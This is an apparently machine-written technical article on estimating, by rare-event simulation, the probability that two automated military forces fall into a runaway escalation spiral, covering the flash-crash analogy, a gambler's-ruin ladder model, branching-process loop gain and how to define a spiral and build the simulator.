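# Estimating the probability of an escalation spiral between two automated forces by rare-event simulation

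## Automated forces that react to each other, and why simulation rarely shows a runaway exchange

Rare-event simulation is a family of methods for estimating the probability of events that ordinary simulation almost never produces. Here the event is an escalation spiral between two automated forces, in which each side's acts provoke the other's until the fighting crosses a stated threshold within a stated time, too fast for people to stop it. Writers on military AI often call the outcome a "flash war".

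An automated force consists of sensors, weapons and software that can detect and respond to an opponent's act without waiting for a person to decide. Usage varies. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence department publication, follows the scholar Heather Roff in placing "automated" systems, such as remotely controlled drones and machines that repeat pre-programmed tasks, at one end of a spectrum and "autonomous" systems, which can select targets, learn and adapt, at the other. The podcast 80,000 Hours, in an interview with the defence analyst Paul Scharre, gives the usual definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The definition of an automated force used here includes even a crude missile battery that fires by a fixed rule, but excludes a remotely piloted drone because a person still chooses each of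 its acts.

Two fixed rules are enough to make a feedback loop. In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the price rise and explains why it did in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day the first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's software then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guesses that the second seller did not own a copy and needed a margin to buy one if an order came in. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 every round, and at that rate a $135 book passes $23 million in 51 rounds. The climb ended when somebody noticed, and the first seller's price fell to $106.23 overnight.

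The corresponding quantity for two armed forces is the loop gain, the average number of further acts that one act causes after passing through both sides' reactions once. If the gain is above 1, the exchange can grow without limit, and a handful of simulated encounters would probably show it. A spiral is harder to detect when the gain is below 1, because the average exchange dies out and a spiral needs a long streak of unlikely reactions. A designer can therefore run a simulation many thousands of times and see nothing wrong.

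Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), an early use of the term "flash war", describes a military version of the bookseller loop. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal data. B's cyber defences trace the intrusion and attack A's infrastructure without human input, and A's defences attack B in return. Once the volume of attacks passes preset limits, the software extends its retaliation to networks that were not involved before. People who notice in time face a dilemma, because whichever side stops first leaves itself open to attack by the other.

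### The flash crash of 2010

The term is borrowed from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. According to Defense One, a mutual fund had started a program to sell E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken five hours. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within milliseconds, bought the contracts and resold them almost at once. According to the official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds during the worst of the crash, about 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Other buyers withdrew and prices collapsed.

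How much the fund's program was to blame is still disputed. The regulators' broader lesson, reprinted in the blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), is that automated selling programs and algorithmic trading strategies can together drain a market of buyers very quickly. This lesson also applies to weapons. In the market, an ordinary event led to a crash that nobody chose, through programs that each followed a rule its owner had reason to like.

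The market analogy is also weak because a market has an operator that can stop everyone at once. According to IFM (2011), a futures-industry training institute, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., just as the contract hit its low for the day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that this short pause was enough to break the loop. Battlefields have no such fail-safe, as Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018). In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, who have military and financial backgrounds, propose a treaty that would put a circuit breaker into every side's systems. They concede that this would be difficult because no central authority controls a battle the way a stock exchange controls its market. An aggressor might also learn to stay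 just below the level that triggers the breaker.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out another difference, which is that the market recovered quickly, while the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic. The flash-war literature tends to pass over a further difference. The crash involved many traders, and much of the fall came from buyers leaving. Two forces firing at each other have no obvious equivalent of a missing buyer, and they can run out of missiles. The crash is good evidence that fast automated systems can produce a collective result nobody designed, but we can infer very little from it about how often two weapon systems would do so.

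### Two views of the danger

Those who expect machine speed to cause inadvertent escalation start from the incentive to automate. Scharre argues in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that large drone swarms will overwhelm human defenders, that the defenders will respond with more autonomy, and that people will end up unable to supervise what they have delegated. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* quotes retired general David Petraeus and a co-author on the next step, in which one side's systems engage at machine speed, the other side's autonomous defences may respond in kind, and the whole sequence takes minutes.

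Keeping a person in the loop is the standard remedy, but its record is mixed. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alert false and did not report it as an attack. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, with people in the loop both times. Scharre blames automation that the operators did not understand. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay adds that human sellers made the 2010 crash worse, and that a commander with minutes to decide will probably defer to the machine's recommendation.

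The closest The Forge comes to a real case is an exchange on 10 February 2018. An armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel then struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russian intervention ended the exchange. The essay attributes the incident to moral hazard, arguing that Iran would hardly have risked a crewed aircraft and that the absence of a pilot made the first step easier to take. This was a clear action-reaction cycle, but it ran at human speed, with leaders choosing the retaliation and an outside power able to stop it.

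Sceptics doubt that governments would build the dangerous arrangement at all. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sets out both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which deals mostly with nuclear forces. He observes that many of the alarming scenarios assume militaries will act against their own habits. Militaries test systems before fielding them, want weapons that work, and dislike losing control of escalation. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further, arguing that no government is likely to hand nuclear launch to a machine, though it counts machine speed among the factors that could push people towards war.

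Some experimental evidence supports this side. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found in wargames, summarised in The Forge, that players retaliated less aggressively for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes games held in 2023 in which 29 people, each with at least ten years in national security, played through a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Players were randomly assigned to two groups that received the same briefing, except that only one group was told how far the rival had built AI into its forces. In the first round the two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference, and over 60% of players in each group mixed diplomatic, economic, informational and military measures.

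That result is limited evidence about flash war. Twenty-nine players is a small sample for detecting a difference. More importantly, the designers had scripted the rival's moves in advance and people made every decision on the players' side, so no machine reacted to another. The experiment tested how officials respond to the idea of an opponent with AI. Lin-Greenberg's games also concern human retaliation, whereas a flash war, if one is possible, would happen before any official made a choice.

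CSIS makes a stronger point when it objects that the other camp's claims about flash wars rest on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games, and that nobody has tested them. Horowitz similarly says that in the nuclear case one can argue logically for either conclusion, and that the evidence to decide between them does not exist. His reasons for calm are also weaker for less destructive weapons, because a government that would never automate a nuclear launch may well automate an interceptor that has seconds to fire.

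Automation at that lower level is already under way. In September 2026, the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* described both sides in Ukraine as rapidly deploying drones and interceptors that use autonomous AI. However, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists told the Associated Press in November that drones able to strike independently had seen only limited use. It also reported that governments at a UN conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, agreed to extend their discussions for two more years and to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. A proposal from seven countries to launch negotiations on a rulebook failed, and the conference made no commitment to binding rules.

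### Runs, probabilities and relative error

Simulation can address how often an encounter between two particular forces with particular rules would become a runaway exchange. It cannot settle the broader question of whether governments will delegate these decisions.

An engagement simulation is a computer model of two armed forces meeting, sensing and acting on each other. Each unit or controller that chooses actions is an agent, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Some parts of the model are random, such as sensor noise, message delays and whether a missile hits. A run is one simulated encounter from start to finish. Repeating a run with new random numbers can change the outcome, so the model implies some probability P that a run ends in a spiral.

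P is a probability per run, but it is easy to misread as a probability per year. To convert it to a yearly probability, an analyst needs to know how many encounters of the simulated kind occur in a year, which the simulation does not provide.

The obvious way to estimate P is naive Monte Carlo: run the simulation n times as it stands, count the k runs that end in a spiral, and report k/n. The method is unbiased, meaning that its answers average out to P over many repetitions of the whole study. It also needs no insight into how spirals come about. Its weakness is scatter. Each run scores 1 for a spiral and 0 otherwise, a quantity with variance P(1−P), so the average of n independent runs has a standard error of √(P(1−P)/n). Whether that is large or small depends on the size of P. An error of one in a million is excellent for a probability of one half and useless for a probability of one in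 ten million. The usual yardstick is therefore the relative error, the standard error divided by P:

relative error = √((1−P)/(nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP) when P is small.

The expected number of spirals is nP, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 spirals, however many runs that takes. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

### The ladder example

A small model with a known answer illustrates the difficulty. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder, and the version reproduced in The Forge has 16 rungs, from "subcrisis disagreement" to "aftermath". According to the essay there, such a ladder is a structural picture and does not capture how a conflict changes as it goes along. The model here uses an even cruder ladder, whose rungs are only numbers from 0 (disengagement) to 20 (a spiral).

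Side A's first act puts the exchange on rung 1. Side B moves next, and the two alternate. Each move raises the exchange by one rung with probability 0.3 or lowers it by one with probability 0.7, regardless of earlier moves. The run ends at rung 0 or rung 20. There is no time limit, but this matters little because seven in ten runs end with B's first move and the average run lasts 2.5 moves.

This is the problem that mathematicians call the gambler's ruin, with rungs in place of coins. Write h(i) for the probability that an exchange now on rung i reaches rung 20 before rung 0. Then h(0) = 0 and h(20) = 1, and on every rung in between the next move gives

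h(i) = 0.3 h(i+1) + 0.7 h(i−1).

Writing the left side as 0.3 h(i) + 0.7 h(i) and collecting terms turns this into

h(i+1) − h(i) = r [h(i) − h(i−1)], where r = 0.7/0.3 = 7/3.

In words, each step up the ladder adds 7/3 times as much probability as the step before it. The first step, from rung 0 to rung 1, adds h(1). The second adds r h(1), and so on up to the twentieth, which adds r¹⁹ h(1). Together the twenty steps must add up to 1, so h(1) × (1 + r + r² + … + r¹⁹) = 1. Summing the geometric series gives

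P = h(1) = (r − 1)/(r²⁰ − 1) ≈ 5.83 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 5.83 in 100 million, one run in 17 million. If up and down were equally likely the answer would be 1 in 20. Two forces that had a thousand such encounters every day would wait 47 years, on average, for a spiral.

Unlike the typical run, those that reach the top take about 44 moves on average, some 31 up and 12 or 13 down. The most direct route, 19 upward moves in a row, has a probability of 0.3¹⁹, or roughly 1.2 in 10 billion. It accounts for only about 0.2% of P, so an analyst who considered only this worst case would miss nearly all of the risk.

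Here is what naive Monte Carlo makes of the ladder:

| Number of runs | Expected spirals | Chance of seeing none | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.058 | 94% | 414% |
| 10 million | 0.58 | 56% | 131% |
| 100 million | 5.8 | 0.3% | 41% |
| 1.7 billion | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

The percentage in the first row understates the problem, because no possible estimate from a million runs is close to the true probability. The runs will most likely produce no spirals, which gives an estimate of zero. If they produce one, the estimate is one in a million, which is 17 times too high. The estimated standard error doesn't reveal the problem either. Analysts normally compute it from the same count, so it is also zero when there are no spirals. A sample with no spirals still gives an upper bound on P, but with a million runs that bound is far above the true value.

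Running the ladder model 1.7 billion times is practical because each run draws only a few random numbers. If one run of an engagement simulation with sensors, terrain and missile flight took a second, the same precision would take 54 years on a single processor, or about 20 days on a thousand. All the runs would have to be repeated whenever somebody changed a policy.

Rare-event methods aim at the same precision with far fewer runs. Importance sampling changes the simulation so that spirals happen more often, then corrects the estimate for that change. The cross-entropy method is used to find the best change to make, and multilevel splitting copies the runs that have escalated furthest. Most published applications deal with air traffic, road vehicles and language models, so anyone who applies their results to opposing weapons has to justify doing so. On the ladder, each method can at least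 be tested by whether it reproduces the probability of 5.83 in 100 million.

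## Deciding what counts as an escalation spiral

On the ladder, a spiral is any run that reaches rung 20, which is easy to check. An engagement simulation has no numbered rungs, only a log of detections, launches, hits and losses, each with a time and a side. Two analysts can read the same log and disagree about whether it shows a spiral, so P is undefined until they agree on a test that classifies every possible log as a spiral or not. Every estimation method takes this test as given, so if the test is poorly chosen, the method will estimate the probability of the wrong event, however precise the estimate is.

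### What strategists mean by a spiral

In strategic studies, the term is associated with the political scientist Robert Jervis. His *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasted two explanations of how wars start. In the spiral model, a state threatens a rival to make it back down, and the rival becomes more hostile instead. In the deterrence model, concessions embolden an aggressor. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, war results from misperception in both models, but the misperceptions are opposite.

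In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral and that research on the subject suffered for it. He writes that people commonly use the term for any self-feeding conflict in which each side's behaviour elicits more conflict from the other. A state may overestimate how readily others give in to threats, or misjudge what others care about, and Van Evera would reserve the name "spiral model" for conflicts that feed on such errors. A state may also knowingly endanger others because it sees no other way to be safe, which he calls a security dilemma.

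Only the common-usage part applies to automated forces, because a missile battery has no beliefs about whether its enemy will yield, but an analyst can see from a log which acts followed which. The analyst also can't assume that force provokes more force, since Bartos and Wehr report that studies of human conflict disagree on this. Severe sanctions against student protesters in the 1960s tended to escalate those conflicts, yet highly coercive regimes tend to have less internal conflict than moderately coercive ones. With software, the analyst can measure the reaction directly by presenting the same hostile act to a controller many times and counting its responses.

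The standard definition of escalation, from the RAND Corporation study *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Morgan and colleagues add that these thresholds exist in the participants' minds. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, for example, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target only because they suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the missiles' first use as a major escalation.

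Morgan and colleagues also distinguish three mechanisms. Deliberate escalation is a choice to cross a threshold, such as Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side intends an act but doesn't realise that the other will see it as escalatory. Their main example is the advance of UN forces through North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war. Accidental escalation results from an act nobody intended. For example, a few German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. One path can combine several mechanisms, as when the accidental bombing of London drew a deliberate reply.

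Writers use "accidental" and "inadvertent" differently. Barrett (2016), in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, calls a nuclear war inadvertent if it begins when one country mistakes an exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction for an attack. For Morgan and colleagues, deliberately escalating on a false report resembles accidental escalation in some ways. These labels depend on what somebody intended or understood, which a log of software decisions doesn't contain. They are more useful for describing runs that have already passed the test for a spiral, with each label tied to something on record. An analyst might label a run accidental if a sensor fault caused the first shot, and inadvertent if the designers of the software that acted first had expected the other side's software to ignore that act.

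An escalation spiral between automated forces is a much smaller event than a war. It could last a minute and end with both governments apologising, so a list of wars would not include it. Still, according to CNAS (2024), truly inadvertent wars are rare and few conflicts have erupted without policymakers' authorisation, which is a fair warning against treating every incident as a near-war.

*Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a newer RAND study, raises a more direct objection. It concludes that escalatory risk is subjective and nonlinear and "cannot be reduced to a single number". That is probably right for the study's subject, which is how rival governments perceive American policy, and it offers 15 factors for judging this. Two fixed pieces of software are easier to analyze because their triggers are in the code. The objection still applies to the choice of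 test, since each reasonable definition of a spiral gives a different probability and none of them is the single correct measure of escalation risk.

### Five choices

An analyst first has to choose a measure of intensity, such as shots fired, units engaged, class of weapon or area of fighting. Two American campaigns against Japan, both described by Morgan and colleagues, show that this choice can determine which escalations the analyst detects. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima caused less death and damage than the first firebombing of Tokyo, yet leaders on both sides saw it as the start of a new phase, a change the analyst would detect by tracking weapon class but not damage. The submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew from almost nothing until it had destroyed the economy, without any single act that changed the terms of the war. To detect that escalation, the analyst would need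 a measure such as the number of ships sunk, because weapon class would not reflect it.

Changes in scope are also hard to count. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, according to The Forge, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, cancelled it less than an hour beforehand, and turned to cyber-attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. A count of shots would miss the cyber-attacks and show the exchange ending with the drone. Morgan and colleagues criticise the ladder metaphor partly because a conflict can grow in several directions that have no agreed order. They also object that climbing takes effort, whereas escalation can happen unintentionally, and write that "you cannot fall up a ladder". This second objection doesn't apply to the ladder example, because all its moves are random. A common compromise is to weight each act by its weapon and target and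 add up the weights, much as researchers score acts on severity scales in crisis games played by language models. The weights are a value judgement, so the analyst should publish them.

Lowering the threshold by one rung on the ladder multiplies the probability by about 7/3, so a threshold at rung 15 gives about 4 in a million instead of 5.83 in 100 million. The threshold should correspond to something that matters outside the simulation, such as the losses at which a government would consider itself at war. It also has to be reachable. If the two sides have 80 missiles between them, the probability of reaching a threshold of 100 launches is zero, whatever the controllers do.

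The time window restricts the count to spirals that happen before people can intervene, so it should last about as long as they would need to notice the exchange, decide to stop it and get the order through. Suppose each move on the ladder takes two seconds and the commanders need a minute. Then only runs that reach rung 20 within 30 moves count, and the probability falls to about 8.3 in a billion, a seventh of the figure without a window. If the commanders are slower, the window is longer and the probability is higher, even though the weapons are the same. If people learn of the fighting only when an alarm sounds, the window should start at the alarm.

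However intense or fast an exchange is, it counts as a spiral only if each side's acts respond to the other's. Morgan and colleagues note that escalation can be unilateral, as when Iraq fired missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War and Israel stayed out. Outside a simulation, it is hard to establish that one act was a response to another. Van den Hengel uses a model of earthquake aftershocks to divide social conflicts in Africa into spontaneous events and events triggered by earlier ones. *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (2024) fits a related model, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, to records of armed conflict. Both studies had to infer the triggering from when and where events occurred.

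A simulation can record, for each launch, the detection that set it off. This is easy for a controller that follows written rules and harder for a neural network, which may react to the whole scene at once. For a neural network, the analyst needs a convention, for example that a launch counts as a response if it comes within ten seconds of detecting a hostile one. The analyst also has to assign each participant to a side. In the drone incident over Israel and Syria in February 2018, the actions alternate between two sides only if the analyst counts Iran and Syria as one side.

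The last choice is whether to add a counterfactual test of whether the escalation depended on both sides. The analyst replays the run twice, each time replacing a different side's controller with a passive one that never fires and keeping the same random numbers for everything else. The run counts as a spiral only if neither replay crosses the threshold. The replacement should take over just after the first act, because any planned attack would pass the test if the attacker were replaced before it began. The wargames that CSIS held in 2023 would fail this test, because the scripted rival would have escalated just as far against players who did nothing.

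### One definition in full

These choices fit into a single statement. Let X be the total weight of all acts by both sides in the last T seconds. Let K be the length of the longest chain of acts in those T seconds in which each act after the first responds to one by the other side. For a run ω, let ω_A and ω_B be its replays with side A or side B passive after the first act. Then

ω is a spiral if and only if

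◇(X ≥ L and K ≥ m) holds in ω, and □(X < L) holds in both ω_A and ω_B.

The symbols come from temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. ◇ means "at some moment in the run" and □ means "at every moment". L is the threshold and m is the required number of links. Because the statement uses only recorded quantities, a short program can check it against any log. The replays add little computation because only runs that pass the first condition need them.

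In this example, every launch has a weight of 1, L = 50, T = 60 seconds and m = 6. The invented runs below show how much each clause affects what counts as a spiral.

| Recorded run | Spiral? | Change that would reverse the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 launches in 50 seconds, with a chain of 9; both replays die out | Yes | Raise L to 70 |
| The same 64 launches spread over three hours | No | Extend T to three hours |
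| 30 launches in 40 seconds, with a chain of 8; both replays die out | No | Lower L to 30 |
| A fires once, B replies with 20 launches, A replies with 40, all within a minute | No | Lower m to 3 |
| A carries out a planned 60-missile strike in under a minute while two patrols trade six shots | No | Drop the replays |

The fourth run is arguable. Somebody worried about disproportionate retaliation would want to count it, and should set m = 3.

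### Loop gain

Whether spirals are likely depends mostly on how many responses each act provokes. A branching process is the simplest model of this. Each act independently provokes a random number of responses, each response provokes more, and the process ends if a generation has no members. Here every act by side A provokes b responses from B on average, and every act by B provokes a responses from A. One act by A leads to b acts by B, which lead to ab further acts by A. That product is the loop gain. If A acts first, the expected total is

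1 + b + ab + ab·b + (ab)² + … = (1 + b)/(1 − ab), provided ab < 1.

With a = b = 0.8, the loop gain is 0.64 and one incident leads to an average of 1.8/0.36 = 5 acts, including the first.

Whether exchanges die out depends on the product of the two sides' average response rates, a and b. If A answers every act with two of its own but B responds only 0.4 times on average, the product is 0.8 and exchanges die out. *Generating Functions and Stability Study of Multivariate Self-Excited Epidemic Processes* (Saichev and Sornette, 2011) gives the general condition for events of several types that trigger one another. The expected total number of events stays finite as long as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of average responses is below 1. For two sides that respond only to each other, that eigenvalue is √(ab), which is below 1 exactly when ab is. If each act also triggers an average of c follow-up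 shots from the same side, the eigenvalue becomes c + √(ab). When a = b = 0.8, adding 0.3 follow-up shots per act raises the eigenvalue from 0.8 to 1.1, which is above the threshold.

The Amazon book prices that Eisen watched were certain to climb because each seller's program responded to every change. Armed forces may fail to detect an act or decide not to respond to it, so an exchange can die out even when the loop gain is above 1.

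The chance of dying out follows from a short argument. Let q be the probability that an exchange started by one act eventually stops. It stops only if the exchange started by each response also stops, so a first act with k responses dies out with probability qᵏ. Averaging over k gives an equation for q, and Okada and Nishiura (2026), in *Computing total progeny distributions of multi-type Galton–Watson processes*, restate the standard result that its smallest nonnegative solution is the right one. If the number of responses follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with mean 1.1 on both sides, then

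q = e^(1.1(q − 1)), which gives q ≈ 0.82.

About 18% of incidents therefore run away. The other 82% stop after about 11 acts on average, so a force could survive several incidents with such an opponent and conclude that nothing was wrong.

"Running away" means growing without limit, which real forces with finite magazines can't do. A definition with a threshold needs the probability of reaching a particular size. For Poisson responses and a threshold of 500 acts in total, with no time window, it is as follows:

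| Average responses per act, each side | Loop gain | Average number of acts | Probability of 500 acts or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 5 | 1 in 60 million |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | unlimited | 3.6% |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | unlimited | 18% |

The probability changes smoothly as the loop gain passes 1, as Okada and Nishiura show in general for the probabilities of finite sizes. Small errors in response rates estimated from data can matter a great deal, because an error of 0.1 in the table's first row changes the probability by a factor of about 20,000.

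The average response doesn't determine how often incidents run away either. Suppose each controller ignores nine acts in ten and answers the tenth with 11 launches. The mean is still 1.1 launches per act and the loop gain is still 1.21, but only about 2% of incidents run away because most end immediately.

The ladder is equivalent to a branching process in which the rung is the number of acts still awaiting an answer. Each move either drops one of these acts (probability 0.7) or replaces it with two new ones (probability 0.3). Each act provokes 0.6 responses on average, so the loop gain is 0.6² = 0.36 and the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 acts, which matches the average run of 2.5 moves.

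### A long streak or a single fault

A spiral on the ladder is an improbable streak of upward moves in a stable system, by forces that behave as they always do. In real forces, a spiral can also follow a rare switch to an unstable system. For example, a shared data feed might fail or a software update might go wrong, after which each act provokes more than one response and further escalation depends little on chance.

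Suppose that in one encounter per million on the ladder, a fault raises the probability of an upward move from 0.3 to 0.6 for the whole run. Each act then provokes 1.2 responses on average, and a third of the faulty runs reach rung 20. The fault adds about 3.3 in 10 million to P, nearly six times as much as all the excursions together. But it raises the upward probability averaged over all encounters only from 0.3 to 0.3000003, so an analyst who measured that average would not detect it.

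The two routes need different estimation strategies and different remedies. An excursion builds up step by step, so a method can find the runs that have partly escalated and work from those. A switch may come without warning, so the analyst has to find the fault behind it and assign it a probability. Making the controllers less reactive reduces excursions, but it does little to prevent switches if the fault overrides the normal settings.

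### Choosing a denominator

An estimate of spiral risk is meaningless without its unit. The ladder's figure of one in 17 million is per encounter, counted from the first act. An analyst could instead report the risk per crisis, defining a crisis as an exchange that reaches rung 5. About one encounter in 51 gets that far, and the probability of going from rung 5 to rung 20 is about 3 in a million. That figure is 51 times larger, though the forces are just as dangerous. If the two forces meet twice in every 100 patrol hours, the same risk is about 1.2 in a billion per patrol hour. A supplier who wants to reassure a ministry will prefer the figure per patrol hour, and a critic will prefer the one per crisis.

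Each denominator suits a different decision. A commander deciding whether to send a patrol needs the risk per patrol hour, while a government in a confrontation needs the risk per crisis. Converting between these measures requires the rate of encounters, which isn't constant. Russia Matters notes the general assumption that the risk of nuclear use, accidental or not, is higher during a crisis or a conventional war. The risk from automated forces probably rises in a crisis too, since they would meet more often and perhaps with more aggressive settings. An average over a quiet year would then be a poor guide to the risk during a crisis.

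The analyst should fix the denominator and every clause of the definition before the first run. The threshold is the most tempting to adjust afterwards. In a million runs of the ladder, the highest rung reached is typically 16 or 17. An analyst who sets the threshold after seeing the results will report zero spirals if it is one rung above the highest reached, and usually about one in a million if it is at that rung. The second figure is about one divided by the number of runs, so almost any other pair of forces would give a similar result. If nobody can justify a single threshold, it is better to list several in advance and report the probability of crossing each.

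## Building a two-sided simulation whose probabilities mean something

With the definition settled, P depends on the simulation's rules and the probabilities the modeller assigned to its random inputs. The ladder has only one such probability, the 0.3 for an upward move, and nobody measured it. Replacing it with 0.31 more than doubles P. An estimate of P is therefore an estimate of how often spirals would occur if the inputs had the stated probabilities. More runs reduce the sampling error but can't correct a wrong input, so the analyst has to list the inputs and justify each one.

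### The random inputs

Tolk (2019), in *Tutorial on the Engineering Principles of Combat Modeling and Distributed Simulation*, divides a combat model into environment, movement, effects, sensing, communications and decision making. Chance can enter through any of these parts. For escalation between automated forces, the inputs that need the most care are these:

| Input | What the modeller has to specify | Where the numbers could come from |
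| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor noise | Size of the errors in position and speed, and how long an error lasts | Test-range trials |
| Misidentification | Probability of taking one kind of object for another | Trials with known targets, recordings of exercises |
| Communication delay | The whole distribution of delays, including lost messages | Network logs, preferably under jamming |
| Initial positions | How often each kind of encounter occurs | Patrol and radar records |
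| Randomness inside each policy | Probability of each action, given what the agent has observed | The code, for one's own side; assumption, for the opponent |
| Shared faults | Probability of each fault, and which agents it affects | Maintenance records, engineering judgement |

An average error rate is not enough to estimate the probability of a spiral, because a spiral may need several errors in a row. Suppose a radar misclassifies a friendly aircraft on 1% of its looks, and a controller fires after three hostile readings in a row. If the errors are independent, three looks produce a false launch one time in a million. If the errors have a persistent cause, such as a wrong entry in the identification library, the same error recurs at every look and the probability is close to one in 100. A trial report that gives only the 1% rate is consistent with both cases.

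Errors can also build up over time. *Dynamical instability in combat models* cites the Patriot missile system's software, in which very small timing errors accumulated until they caused gross errors in detection and range. A simulation that drew an independent range error at each sweep would not reproduce that failure.

*The stochastic versus deterministic argument for combat simulations* warns that replacing a minor random input with its average almost always biases the outcome, and gives examples from attrition, detection, tracking and queues. On the ladder, the average move is 0.4 rungs downward, so a version that used the average would end every exchange immediately and put P at zero.

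Some inputs have no good source. Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, told the US Defense Department that its combat models were seldom verified or evaluated well, and that military science is full of variables nobody can accurately measure or anticipate. They doubted that "validation" was the right word, because it suggests more certainty than the subject allows. The practical answer is to mark each input as measured, judged or assumed, and to repeat the estimate with other plausible values for the judged and assumed inputs.

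### What each method requires of the simulator

Naive Monte Carlo only requires a simulation that can be rerun with new random numbers. The rare-event methods require more access to the simulation, which is much easier to build in at the start than to add later.

Importance sampling alters the probabilities of some inputs and then weights each run by its likelihood ratio, the probability of the run under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The analyst therefore needs to know the original probability of every altered draw and be able to substitute another distribution. Draws that the analyst leaves alone cancel out of the ratio, so their probabilities can remain unknown. If a supplier delivers a controller as a sealed program, the analyst can still alter the sensor readings that go into it, but not the random choices it makes inside. The cross-entropy method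 has the same requirements.

Multilevel splitting doesn't require knowing any input probabilities, but it has to copy runs partway through. In the version in *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021), each run that reaches a level gets a fixed number of independent continuations. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) describes a version that discards the runs that got least far and replaces them with new ones started from states on the paths of the better runs. In both versions, the simulator must stop in the middle of an exchange, save everything that affects what happens next, and resume from there many times.

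The saved state has to include the missiles in flight, the messages in transit, the remaining ammunition and the memories of both sides' controllers. A controller built from a recurrent neural network carries an internal summary of what it has observed so far. If a copy restarts with that summary blank, the controller has no record of the battle up to that point, and the estimate describes a different system from the one being studied. The saved state also has to include whatever is needed to detect a spiral, such as the acts in the last 60 seconds and the current chain of responses. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) stores the state of the model together with the state of the property being tested. It also warns that sending such a state over a slow connection can take orders of magnitude longer than running a short simulation locally.

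When the simulator restores a saved state, it must give each copy a new random seed. The saved state normally includes the position of the random number generator, so copies that keep it will all repeat the same future. Even with new seeds, copies share whatever the simulator drew before the save. If it sets which missiles are duds at the start of a run, every copy has the same duds, which is correct but makes the copies less varied. If all the randomness is in the starting conditions and both controllers are deterministic, the copies will be identical and splitting in this form gains nothing.

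*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) adds that the details of the copying step strongly affect the quality of the estimate for processes that advance in discrete steps, as most engagement simulations do.

The counterfactual replays in the definition of a spiral also require the other random numbers to stay the same when a controller is replaced. If all draws come from a single sequence, removing a controller shifts every later draw, and the replay becomes an unrelated battle. Each random input therefore needs its own sequence, and replaying a run produced by splitting requires a record of every change of seed.

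### A simple model in which extra troops lose the battle

Even a simulation that meets all these requirements can respond erratically to its inputs. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, showed this at the RAND Corporation with a model of two forces, Red and Blue, that contains no randomness at all. A later thesis by a US Marine Corps major, Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, lists its rules:

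| Rule | Blue | Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Troops lost per time step | Red's strength ÷ 2,048 | Blue's strength ÷ 512 |
| Calls for reinforcements if | Red/Blue is 4 or more, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | Red/Blue is 2.5 or less, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
| Withdraws if | Red/Blue is 10 or more, or Blue is below 70% of its starting strength | Red/Blue is 1.5 or less, or Red is below 70% of its starting strength |

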